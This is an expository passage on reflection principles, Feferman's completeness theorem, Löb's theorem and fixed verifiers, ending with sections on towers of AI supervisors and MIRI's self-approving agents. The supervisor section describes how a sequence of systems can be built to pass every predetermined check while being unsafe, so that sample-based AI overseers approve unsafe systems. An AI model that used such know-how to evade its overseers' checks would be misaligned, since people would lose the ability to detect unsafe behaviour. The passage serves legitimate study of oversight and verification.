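- If T does not prove φ, then "no number codes a T-proof of φ" is itself a true statement that all numbers have a checkable property. The axiom follows from it because the "if" part is false.

So the next stage stays within the same bound, and taking unions cannot break it either.

This bound implies that some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)" can't be proved at any stage of local reflection. A program with an oracle that tells it whether any ordinary program halts could list everything that follows from PA and all true statements of the form "all numbers have P". But even with that oracle, no program can list exactly the true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)".

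In the long run, local reflection gets no further than consistency, even though a single use of it gives more than all the finite consistency stages together. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) states a theorem that helps explain how both can be true. If a program lists statements of the form "all numbers have P", and adding them to PA gives a consistent theory, then that theory does not prove all of PA's local reflection axioms. Every stage of a consistency progression is a theory of this kind, so no single stage proves all of these axioms, although each one is provable at some stage of some consistency progression.

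The two-case argument fails for uniform reflection because each axiom covers infinitely many cases. Each case may follow from PA and some truth, but different cases may need different truths, and a finite proof cannot use infinitely many of them.

However, the argument shows that uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection. Suppose that PA + Rfn(PA) were inconsistent. By the two-case argument, PA would also be inconsistent with some true statement "all numbers have P", and so would prove that some number lacks P when none does. Uniform reflection, with the code for P as the variable, rules this out for every P at once. The two-case argument can be carried out in PA, so PA + RFN(PA) proves that PA + Rfn(PA) is consistent. PA + Rfn(PA) cannot prove its own consistency.

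Feferman's completeness theorem is that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of a uniform reflection progression from PA. The proof relied on Joseph Shoenfield's 1959 result that PA with the ω-rule proves every arithmetical truth. This rule allows ∀x φ(x) to be inferred from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, provided that a program can generate their proofs. Ordinary proofs are finite and cannot use such a rule, but iterated uniform reflection can reproduce its effect.

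The result also depends on the logic. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but lacks the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Frittaion gives a new proof of Albert Dragalin's theorem that iterated uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic again proves exactly what the ω-rule proves. But in this logic, the ω-rule does not prove every arithmetical truth.

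### A modern proof in three steps

Feferman's proof is notoriously intricate. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a much simpler one that uses computable orderings instead of notations from O. A computable ordering arranges numbers so that a program can tell which of any two comes first.

Pakhomov and colleagues first turn any sentence φ of arithmetic into a computable ordering L that is well-ordered exactly when φ is true. The construction is easy if φ is "all numbers have P". The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on go into a line one at a time, with k at the right end if 0, 1, …, k all have P and at the left end otherwise. If φ is true, the numbers stand in their usual order, which is well-ordered. If m is the first number that lacks P, then m+1 stands to the left of m, m+2 to the left of m+1, and so on forever, so the line is not well-ordered. For more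 complex sentences, the construction forms a tree of partial attempts to refute φ and flattens it into a line, so that a complete refutation would appear as an endless descent.

**Step 2. Induction replaces well-ordering.** PA can quantify over numbers but not over arbitrary sets of numbers, so it cannot directly express that L is well-ordered. It can express induction along L: if each element has a property whenever all the elements to its left have it, then every element has the property. Like PA's own induction, this is a family of axioms, one for each property expressible in PA's language.

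PA plus these axioms proves φ. In the example, suppose that m is the first number that lacks P, and consider the property "less than m". The condition for induction holds for every number below m, because those numbers have the property. It also holds for each number k from m onwards, because k+1 is to the left of k and lacks the property. Induction then implies that every number is less than m, including m itself, which is impossible. So every number has P. For other sentences, the proof uses ACA₀, a theory that extends PA with sets of numbers but proves no new sentences of arithmetic.

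**Step 3: obtain the induction from reflection.** We add one element to the right-hand end of L and iterate uniform reflection along the extended order, with one stage for each element. We claim that the stage at any element a proves induction up to every earlier element b. To prove this, we may assume by Löb's theorem that PA proves it. Stage a then proves that, for every c before b, stage b proves induction up to c. Stage a also has uniform reflection for stage b, so it proves that induction holds up to every c before b, and hence up to b itself. One more use of reflection, applied to the stage at the added element, then gives induction along all of L, and hence φ.

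None of the three steps assumes that φ is true. If φ is false, the construction still produces theories that prove φ, but L is not well-ordered and the theories are not sound. A proof of φ from this construction is therefore only as trustworthy as the claim that L is well-ordered, which is equivalent to φ, so Feferman's theorem has the same limitation as Turing's.

### How long the progressions have to be

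Feferman's proof needed only ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues lowered the limit to ω^ω by using a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight in the first step to get the shortest possible orderings. The length needed depends on how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate in the statement:

| Form of the true statement | Enough along some computable ordering | Enough along some notation in O |
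|---|---|---|
| For all x, P(x) | a finite length | ω + 1 |
| For all x there is a y such that, for all z, P(x, y, z) | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| The same pattern with five quantifiers | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |

Every two further quantifiers raise the exponent by one. A finite length is enough in the first row because a computable ordering can encode information even with only a few elements. For a statement in that row, Ash and Knight's construction gives an ordering with one element if the statement is true. If the program computing the ordering finds a counterexample, it adds a copy of the fractions, which contains infinite descending sequences. In O, by contrast, each finite ordinal has only one notation, so notations can encode information only from ω onwards.

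The bounds for computable orderings are sharp from the second row on. For each n ≥ 1, some true statement with 2n alternating quantifiers has no proof along any such ordering of length ω^n or less. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the bounds for individual rows are also sharp for notations in O, but have not proved it. They did prove that the overall limit of ω^ω cannot be lowered, since for any smaller ordinal, some true sentence has no proof along any notation for that ordinal.

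### Contrived and natural notations

Turing had considered using ordinals to classify theorems by "depth", counting a theorem as deeper if its proof needs a later stage. His completeness theorem undermines this classification for statements of the form "all numbers have P", because no true statement of this form needs a stage later than ω+1. Feferman's theorem undermines it for arithmetic as a whole. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as partly a negative result because it shows that the smallest ordinal that suffices to prove a sentence is not a good measure of the sentence's strength. Turing had intended to use large ordinals with simple descriptions, but the proofs use "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way".

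The measure works much better with natural notations, whose definitions do not depend on the statement to be proved. The standard example covers the ordinals below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each is a finite sum of powers of ω, such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 5. A program can compare two of these sums by starting with the highest powers, much as one compares decimal numbers digit by digit. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen used induction along this ordering, together with very elementary reasoning, to prove that PA is consistent.

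With such notations, the number of steps does reflect what a theory can prove. If we start from a very weak arithmetic with hardly any induction and add consistency statements along the standard notations, then after ε₀ steps the theory proves the same statements of the form "all numbers have P" as PA does. Matching PA + Con(PA) takes another ε₀ steps, for a total of ε₀·2. Contrived notations break this relationship in both directions. Walsh cites Georg Kreisel's result that, for any consistent theory with computable axioms, induction along some odd presentation of ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, can prove the theory consistent. Lev Beklemishev showed conversely that, for any such theory and any computable ordinal, however large, induction along some odd presentation of that ordinal fails to prove the theory consistent.

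Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" notation. Walsh notes that without one, the hope of proving every true statement of the form "all numbers have P" by iterating consistency along natural notations is not even an exact conjecture. In *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra* (2023), Beklemishev takes up Turing's classification programme and identifies its dependence on notations as the main problem. Logicians can avoid the choice between notations by doing what Turing suggested, which was to fix one notation for a large ordinal and use only the positions below it. Depth then has a definite meaning, but a single theory already proves everything that these stages prove, and there are truths that this theory cannot prove.

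## Whether an automatic rule for extending a verifier is itself a fixed verifier

Once logicians fix a notation in advance, a single theory proves everything that the stages along it prove. Similarly, if a program generates all of a verifier's extensions, one fixed verifier accepts everything that any version accepts, so the limits on fixed verifiers apply to the whole sequence.

### One verifier for all the versions

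The argument has three premises:

- A program can check certificates for each version.
- A program E, the extension rule, turns the description of any version into the description of the next.
- Every version is sound.

We can build a verifier U from these. A certificate for U consists of a number n and a certificate for version n. U starts with the first version, applies E until it reaches version n, and uses that version to check its certificate. U's rules never change, so it is a fixed verifier, and it accepts a claim exactly when some version does. Since every version is sound, U is sound. It therefore fails to certify infinitely many programs that never halt, and no version in the sequence certifies any of them.

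However elaborate the extension rule E is, the starting version and the original E determine every later version as long as nothing comes in from outside. This holds even if E analyzes which claims earlier versions failed to certify, trains a neural network to propose new axioms, or rewrites its own code. Going past the finite stages along one ordinal notation makes no difference either, because a program can still list the axioms of all the stages up to that notation.

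The third premise matters because a verifier that may withdraw its verdicts can eventually settle on the correct verdict about whether each program halts, which no sound verifier can do. Suppose version t accepts "M never halts" for every program M that has not halted within t steps. For each program, the verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct. But every version wrongly accepts this claim for some programs that halt later, and in general nobody can tell whether a current verdict is final.

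Automatic growth can still be worthwhile because U may certify far more than the first version. For the consistency progression starting from PA, U is the theory S(ω), which proves infinitely many consistency statements that PA cannot. But anyone who trusts E to keep producing sound versions could adopt U immediately.

### How far the complexity ceiling rises

By Chaitin's theorem, a sound theory cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity much greater than the length of the theory's description. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) puts it, an axiom system with a finite description has "limited information content". A description of U needs only the first version, the rule E and a short routine for applying E repeatedly. If the first version and its search procedure take 10,000 bits and E takes 2,000, even the billionth version cannot prove that any specific string has a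 complexity much above 12,000 bits.

Turing's completeness theorem gets past this ceiling only because whoever supplies the notation also supplies the information that the theory lacked. K(x) > n means that, for every t, no program of at most n bits prints x within t steps. This has the form "all numbers have P", so if it is true, it has a proof at stage ω+1 along some notation. But the program inside that notation has to contain x. Since x has no description of n bits or fewer, the notation must be at least about n bits long.

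### Why no program can recognise every notation

A growing verifier can escape the argument only if it receives input that no program could supply. In logic, the natural candidate for such input is the judgement that a given number denotes an ordinal in Kleene's system O.

Turing's trick shows why no program can make all these judgements. Given a program M, let P(t) be "M does not halt within t steps". Applied to P, the trick produces a number that is a genuine notation exactly when M never halts. A program that listed all the genuine notations could therefore be used to list all the programs that never halt, which no program can do.

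Recognising notations is much harder than the halting problem. It is as hard as deciding whether every infinite sequence of numbers satisfies a given arithmetical condition, so even an oracle for all the truths of arithmetic would not be enough. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Progressions of theories* (Franzen, 2003), the logician Torkel Franzén wrote that if we know the notation for a theory in a progression is genuine, the theory expresses part of what we implicitly know.

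Perhaps we could avoid judging notations one at a time by choosing a whole path through O. A path contains one notation for each computable ordinal, each built from the earlier ones, so the theories along it form a single growing sequence. Parsons and Sieg (2017) note in their obituary of Feferman, *In Memoriam*, that uniform reflection along suitable paths proves every truth of arithmetic.

Feferman and Spector's *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) shows that other paths achieve much less. Along any path whose definition is no more complex than that of O itself, some true statement of the form "all numbers have P" has no proof at any stage. Franzén emphasises that the result is very general and does not depend on the details of how the theories are defined.

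Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, strengthened this. Suppose that for every n, some theory along such a path proves either the formula A(n) or its negation. Then an ordinary program can already decide A(n) for every n. Because the path has such a simple definition, one theory on it must settle all the cases, so a program can list that theory's theorems until either A(n) or its negation appears.

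If A(n) is "program n never halts", no program can decide every case, so the theories along the path leave at least one case unsettled. The unsettled claim must be true, because if the program halted, PA could verify its run and so refute the claim. No program can generate such a path, yet the theories along it settle every case of a problem only if a program can solve that problem.

### Turing on intuition

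Turing thought that people supply the missing steps by intuition. In his thesis, he described intuition as making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, which are often, but not always, correct. He described ingenuity as arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that the intuitive steps become hard to doubt. A formal theory turns the intuitive steps into rules in advance, which leaves only the ingenuity of finding proofs.

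Since Gödel's theorem rules out replacing all mathematical intuition with a fixed set of formal rules, Turing looked for a logic in which the only intuitive step would be recognising that a formula represents an ordinal. He wanted proofs to show clearly where they used intuition and to use as little of it as possible. Most importantly to him, it had to be beyond reasonable doubt that the logic gave correct results whenever the intuitive steps were correct.

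According to Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Turing and Gödel agreed that the step from one theory to a stronger one is not mechanical. Gödel thought people might have a systematic but non-mechanical method for taking it. His main example was the search for stronger axioms of infinity, which give more information about the size of the universe of sets. He conceded in 1972 that this was not yet a well-defined procedure.

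According to *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, Turing thought that a computer that could learn might discover new rules and so overcome incompleteness, as mathematicians presumably do. But a learning machine that gets no input from its environment is still a single program. If all the rules it discovers are sound, one fixed verifier accepts everything it will ever certify. This argument does not cover the machines Turing had in mind because, as Sieg notes, they interact with their environment.

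Nobody has shown that human intuition goes beyond what a program could produce. Turing made a similar point in 1950, replying that people who used Gödel's theorem against machine intelligence had only assumed that the human mind had no such limits. If some program could generate all the judgements people will ever make about notations, and those judgements were correct, a fixed verifier would accept everything people could ever prove with them. People might still be unable to recognise that this verifier was sound.

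### Autonomous progressions

One way to rely less on intuition is to use a notation to number a stage only after a theory at an earlier stage has proved that the notation denotes an ordinal. Kreisel suggested this requirement, which Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, calls an autonomy or "boot-strap" condition. For example, the starting theory might prove that a certain ordering is well-ordered, which permits extensions along that ordering. One of the resulting theories might then prove that a longer ordering is well-ordered, which permits further extensions.

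Feferman and Kurt Schütte showed in 1964 that this process stops at an ordinal called Γ₀ for one family of theories, those that formalise predicative mathematics. Predicative mathematics does not allow defining a set in terms of a collection that contains it.

Γ₀ is far larger than ε₀, the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. We can list all the ordinals with this property in order, then make a second list of those that occupy their own positions in the first, so that item number α is α itself. We repeat this step with each new list, and at limit stages we keep only the ordinals that appear in every earlier list. Γ₀ is the first ordinal that we cannot reach from below by adding ordinals already reached and using these lists, even if the number of times we repeat the step can be any ordinal already reached.

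An autonomous progression is also a fixed verifier, because a single program can run the whole approval process. The program lists the theorems of every approved theory, picks out those which state that an ordering is well-ordered, and approves the corresponding extensions. It approves suitable notations for every ordinal below Γ₀, but no stage proves that an ordering of length Γ₀ is well-ordered. Someone who trusts every stage can see that such an ordering is well-ordered, since all its shorter initial parts are, but this is a judgement about the process as a whole.

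Autonomy makes the extensions trustworthy, but it still allows contrived notations. In a post the next day, Franzén considered a standard sequence of consistency extensions of PA that runs through all the ordinals below ε₀. For any theory in this sequence, a modified version of Turing's trick gives an approved notation for just ω+1 whose theory proves that the chosen theory is consistent. The length of an autonomous progression is therefore a poor measure of its strength. What matters to Franzén is that we can argue that the theorems obtained with approved notations are part of what we implicitly know.

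### Whether random input helps

The argument about U does not cover a program that tosses coins. Such a program can do some things that no deterministic program can, such as produce an endless, uncomputable sequence of bits.

Random choices cannot help a program produce one particular infinite sequence. Levin's *Forbidden Information* cites a 1956 theorem that if a randomised program has a positive chance of computing a specific infinite sequence, an ordinary program can compute it too. Suppose a randomised growing verifier had a positive chance of staying sound and certifying every program that never halts. With the same chance, we could use it to compute which programs halt. By the theorem, an ordinary program could then do so too, which is impossible.

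Levin asks whether chance might at least produce a consistent completion of PA, which means accepting either each statement or its negation without contradiction. It was not obvious that chance would fail, because the answers need not be true and PA has many such completions. Levin describes an artificial theory R for which chance succeeds. No program can complete R, but R comes with a list of pairs of axioms, and tossing a coin to choose one axiom from each pair gives a consistent completion with 99% probability.

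This does not work for PA. Levin's proof uses a number such as Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. Any completion that answers all statements of n bits contains almost n bits of information about the start of Ω, so a randomised program finds one with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly.

Levin then asks whether any other physical process could do better. His Independence Postulate is that a sequence we can find in the physical world shares hardly any information with a mathematically defined sequence, beyond what is contained in the instructions for finding the first and defining the second. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) explains that if this is right, no physical process can produce a completion of PA. Levin uses the postulate to argue against Gödel's hope that new axioms will keep becoming evident until every clear mathematical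 question has an answer.

The postulate does not follow from Levin's theorem. Levin supports the postulate with proofs that neither computation nor chance can increase information about a given target, and compares it to the physical principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat. He accepts that nobody can rule out an unexplained source of such information. Even if true, the postulate rules out only complete sets of answers. People can still find individual new axioms that are true and useful, and coin tosses can supply some true ones, such as the statement that a particular random string is complex.

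### Towers of AI supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita applies undecidability to a tower of AI systems in which each one supervises the system below it. The paper names three proposals as examples:

- **Debate**, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge.
- **Iterated amplification**, in which an overseer becomes stronger by splitting up tasks among AI assistants.
- **Recursive reward modelling**, in which models trained on human judgements help people to judge the next models.

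The argument starts with a theorem about self-modifying systems, which applies to any fixed safety property and any fixed update rule that turns each program into its next version, provided three conditions hold. The effect of an update must depend only on a program's behaviour, the update must make at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never halts must count as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having an unchanged safety status.

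The tower theorem assumes that every supervisor can carry out any computation and modifies itself under an update rule of this kind. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify in advance that a supervisor will keep working correctly, and that adding another supervisor on top only moves the problem up a level. On this account, a weaker supervisor would not help, because the system below could misbehave in ways the supervisor would miss.

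The theorem about updates is correct, but it doesn't apply to any particular supervisor. A problem is undecidable when no single algorithm correctly answers all of its infinitely many questions. Whether one supervisor stays reliable is a single question, and somebody may be able to prove the answer.

A system can keep changing and still have a permanent safety certificate. Suppose a program counts as safe if it returns 0 on input 0. Each update adds 1 to the program's output on every input from 2 upwards, and adds its output on input 1 to its output on input 0. On input 0, the updated program therefore runs the old one on both 0 and 1, and halts only if both runs halt. If the program starts by returning 0 on every input, every update changes its behaviour, but PA can prove by induction that it always stays safe.

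This update rule satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem. A program that never halts still never halts after any update, and a program that returns 1 on input 1 and 0 on every other input becomes unsafe at its first update. The example therefore refutes Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have such a certificate.

The claim about weak supervisors holds if they judge a system only by its outputs on a limited set of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if we know in advance which inputs a supervisor will check at each stage, we can construct a sequence of systems that passes every check and is unsafe at every stage. Choosing the test inputs at random would defeat this construction, but could still miss rare failures. AI overseers that rely on samples of behaviour could therefore approve unsafe systems.

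But a supervisor can also require a certificate. Without running a program, Lean's kernel can check a proof that the program never halts, and one finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker does not need to be as capable as the system that found the proof, and it does not need to modify itself, so the tower theorem does not apply to it. Interactive proofs go further by letting a weak verifier query a much more powerful prover.

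Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such method, proof-carrying code, in which a system has to attach a proof of safety before it acts. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and also objects that repeated certification has no general guarantee of correctness. But a proof checker's soundness depends on its rules and code, which people can examine once and then leave unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the paper's theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, although that restriction limits how far a system can improve itself.

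Towers still have two limits. First, every finite tower has a top supervisor that no other supervisor checks. This is true of any finite chain of checks and doesn't depend on a theorem about computation. Second, if a program creates every supervisor and all their verdicts are sound, the argument about U shows that the tower will fail to certify some safe programs. Neither limit makes the tower certify an unsafe program.

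### What outside input adds

Amplification and recursive reward modelling are not fully automatic, because people's judgements go into the training. If the extension rule E receives an input at every step, such as a person's judgement, a measurement or a batch of test results, we can still describe the whole process as a fixed verifier by including a record of these inputs in each certificate. The verifier reruns the extensions from the record and then checks the claim. Its rules never change, but its verdicts are only as reliable as the records people give it.

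A small amount of correct input can let a verifier settle many more questions. *Algorithmic information theory* explains that the first 10,000 bits of Ω, about 1,250 characters of text, would settle whether each program shorter than 10,000 bits halts. We can run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the probabilities of those that have halted. Once the total reaches the number given by the 10,000 bits, any shorter program still running will never halt, because its halting would raise the total above what those bits allow.

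Suppose somebody supplies the wrong bits. If the number is too high, the total never reaches it, and the verifier waits forever without certifying anything. If the number is too low, the verifier may certify that a program never halts when it does halt later. The mistake would eventually show up in the running total, but no program can calculate in advance how long that might take. Until then, the verifier has no general way to tell the wrong bits from the right ones.

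New evidence about the physical world raises the same problem of trust. An engineer can extend the earlier braking verifier to icy roads by adding a term for friction, a rule for calculating stopping distances and a measured value for ice. No program could have derived that value from the old rules, so the verifier can now certify claims it could not certify before. But if the engineer took the measurement on wet asphalt and labelled it "ice", the verifier will apply its rules correctly and still certify stopping distances that are far too short.

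## When a new rule is safe to trust

A progression of theories can go wrong if it starts from a false axiom, relies on a wrong description of an earlier theory or uses a number that only looks like an ordinal notation, much as the braking verifier went wrong because of a mislabelled measurement. Without such mistakes, every stage proves only truths. Finding out whether there has been a mistake is the harder problem, because a false axiom may never lead to a contradiction and a consistent theory cannot prove its own reliability.

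### What keeps a progression true

Three conditions are enough:

- The starting theory's axioms are true.
- Whenever a reflection principle refers to an earlier theory, it describes that theory's axioms correctly.
- The notation denotes a genuine ordinal.

The proof is by induction, assuming at each stage that the axioms of all earlier stages are true. Each axiom of the new stage is either a starting axiom, which is true, or a uniform reflection axiom about some earlier theory T. Since T's axioms are true and deduction preserves truth, everything T proves is true, which makes the reflection axiom true as well. If T were described wrongly, the axiom would be about some other theory, which might prove falsehoods. The same argument works for consistency statements and local reflection.

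The assumption about earlier stages is safe because ordinals are well-ordered, so if any stages were bad, there would be an earliest bad one. With a fake notation, the stages can descend forever, so there may be no earliest bad stage.

A description can also pick out the right axioms and still make the consistency statement useless. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) warns against defining a theory as the largest consistent part of some list of axioms. Suppose we go through PA's axioms in order and keep each one only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it. Since PA is consistent, we keep them all. But PA easily proves that a theory described in this way is consistent, so adding the consistency statement adds nothing new to PA. This does not violate Gödel's second theorem, which requires a description that a program can follow to list the axioms. Brauer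 therefore requires the formula that defines the axioms to copy the description under which people accept them.

### Two false starting axioms

Let A be the consistent but false theory PA + "PA is inconsistent". Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, points out that A contradicts its own consistency statement, Con(A). Every PA proof is also a proof in A, so if A is consistent, PA is too. A + Con(A) therefore proves both that PA is consistent and that it is not. The new axiom, Con(A), is true and the old one, "PA is inconsistent", is false, but we can't tell from the contradiction alone which to drop.

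Some false axioms never cause a contradiction of this kind. Let E be the statement "whenever PA proves that some number has a checkable property, some number does have it". E is true because PA is sound, so the theory B = PA + ¬E has a false axiom.

No true statement π of the form "all numbers have P", where P is checkable, is enough to prove E when added to PA. Suppose PA + π proved E. Then PA + π could prove its own consistency as follows. If PA refuted π, PA would prove that some number lacks P. By E, some number would lack P, contradicting π. So PA does not refute π, which means that PA + π is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like PA + π that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. But the axioms of PA + π are true, so it is consistent. Hence PA + π does not prove E, and PA + π + ¬E is consistent.

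We add consistency statements to B along a genuine notation. Suppose that all stages before a given one are consistent. Then their consistency statements are true, and each has the form "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". A contradiction at the given stage would use only finitely many of these statements, which we can combine into a single true statement π. But PA + π + ¬E is consistent, so there is no contradiction. So every stage is consistent, even though it contains the false axiom ¬E.

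Calculation cannot reveal the mistake either. If B proved a false statement "some number has P", then PA plus the true statement "no number has P" would prove E, which is impossible. If B proved a false statement "all numbers have P", B could also verify a counterexample and would be inconsistent. The same is true of every later stage. B is wrong only about more complex statements, such as ¬E, which no single calculation can confirm or refute.

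Local reflection does no better than consistency here. The two-case argument in Feferman's analysis shows that each local reflection axiom for a stage follows either from that stage or from a true statement of the form "all numbers have P", so the theory remains consistent.

Uniform reflection reveals the mistake in one step. B contains PA, so uniform reflection for B implies E, the statement that every existential claim PA proves about a checkable property is true. E contradicts B's axiom. Halbach mentions a simpler example, a theory with an axiom P(n) for each number n and another axiom stating that some number lacks P. No finite set of these axioms is contradictory, but uniform reflection combines the separate cases into "all numbers have P", which contradicts the other axiom.

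A false theory can remain consistent after one round of uniform reflection. Let C be PA plus the false axiom "PA + RFN(PA) is inconsistent". Adding uniform reflection for C to C gives the same theory as adding this axiom to PA + RFN(PA), and that theory is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A second round proves that PA + RFN(PA) is consistent, contradicting the axiom.

Feferman's completeness theorem implies that every false axiom in the language of arithmetic eventually produces a contradiction along some genuine notation. The axiom's negation is true, so some uniform reflection progression from PA proves it. The matching progression from the theory with the false axiom also proves the negation, which contradicts the axiom. This is not a practical test, because the proof constructs the notation using the fact that the negation is true.

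### Löb's theorem

Where checking for contradictions is not enough, a theory cannot make up for it by proving its own reliability. Halbach gives a short proof that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves all of its own local reflection axioms. Suppose T does, and let G be its Gödel sentence, so that T proves "G holds if and only if T has no proof of G". T then proves Prov_T(G) → ¬G. One of its reflection axioms is Prov_T(G) → G. Together these imply that T has no proof of G, which is equivalent to G, so T proves G. That proof can be checked in T, so T also proves Prov_T(G) and therefore ¬G, which makes T inconsistent.

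Löb's theorem is stronger. It shows that T cannot prove even one statement of the form Prov_T(φ) → φ unless T already proves φ. A direct proof, without Gödel's second theorem, shows more clearly how the self-reference works. Gödel's method gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (Prov_T(L) → φ). Suppose T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ.

1. T proves that if it has a proof of L, it also has a proof of Prov_T(L) → φ, because the two are provably equivalent.
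2. T proves that if it has a proof of L, it also has a proof of Prov_T(L), because checking a proof is a calculation.
3. Combining these, T proves that if it has a proof of L, it has a proof of φ.
4. By the supposition, T therefore proves Prov_T(L) → φ. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can verify its proof of L, so it proves Prov_T(L). With step 4, it proves φ.

A consistent theory cannot prove its own reliability in general, or even for one claim that it has not yet proved. But it can prove that weaker rules are reliable. For example, PA proves uniform reflection for each finite set of its own axioms.

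In a progression of theories, each later theory proves that the earlier one is reliable. The earlier theory cannot prove that the later one is reliable, because the later theory contains the earlier one, so the earlier theory would be proving its own reliability. At most, an old version of a verifier can prove that the new version accepts only what the old one could already prove, which is how the proof checker Milawa approves its extensions. New axioms need support from outside the old version.

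### An agent that approves its own successor

The same difficulty arises for an AI system that must decide whether to rewrite itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began studying this problem with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like a tile.

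*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this type. The agent has a default action for each situation, called its fallback. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action, with a proof in a theory T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. (Expected utility is a score for how good the outcome is, averaged over the possibilities.) The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

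Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′ and has a fallback at least as good as the old one. To approve it, the agent has to prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either use its fallback or take an action with a valid proof in T′ that the action is at least as good. The fallback case is trivial. In the other case, the agent also needs the premise that if T′ proves an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.

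That premise is a case of uniform reflection for T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove the premise only if it already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. So an agent that reasons in a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

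The agent could avoid the premise by working out exactly what the successor will do and checking each action itself, but that would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. In a 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares called reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in more abstract terms.

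Giving an agent an axiom that its own theory is reliable makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. The agent can press it now or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

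A Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program, rewrites itself only if it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on unchanged. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better, because it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, any statement could be proved in it, and the unchanged machine might happen to accept a proof that leads it to the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out.

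### Weaker successors

An agent can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with a higher Tₙ allows more rewrites, but the agent still loses some proving power with each one.

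They regard a 2013 result by Fallenstein as more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that the next is reliable about statements of the form "all numbers have P". An agent can therefore keep moving from one theory to the next indefinitely.

We can build such a sequence by counting down from an event that never happens. As before, let S(0) be PA and let each S(k+1) be S(k) + Con(S(k)). Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if x is the smallest code of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then S(x − n) is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, no such x exists, so the axiom is true and Tₙ is sound. To prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ considers two cases:

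- If x exists, it must be larger than n, because Tₙ can check all the numbers up to n. Tₙ's axiom then states that S(x − n) is consistent. That theory includes PA and the statement that S(x − n − 1) is consistent, which is all that Tₙ₊₁ amounts to in this case.
- If x does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.

If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, its proofs of statements of the form "all numbers have P" can be trusted. If it proved such a statement and some number lacked P, it could also verify the counterexample, which would make it inconsistent. "The AI never does a certain harm" has this form if a program can check each time step. "Somebody will press the button" does not, because it claims that some suitable time exists, so the agent cannot use its successor's proofs of that claim as a reason to wait. These theories are as contrived as Turing's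 notations. Walsh notes that all known endless descents in consistency strength depend on self-reference or other logical tricks.

*Vingean Reflection*, Abram Demski's summary of a MIRI workshop, compares several attempts. Marcello's Waterfall overcomes the Löbian obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox. The Consistency Waterfall and Model Polymorphism avoid both problems. But an agent that uses a waterfall must modify itself at every step so that its past self can still trust it. Model Polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, though only for some of its goals.

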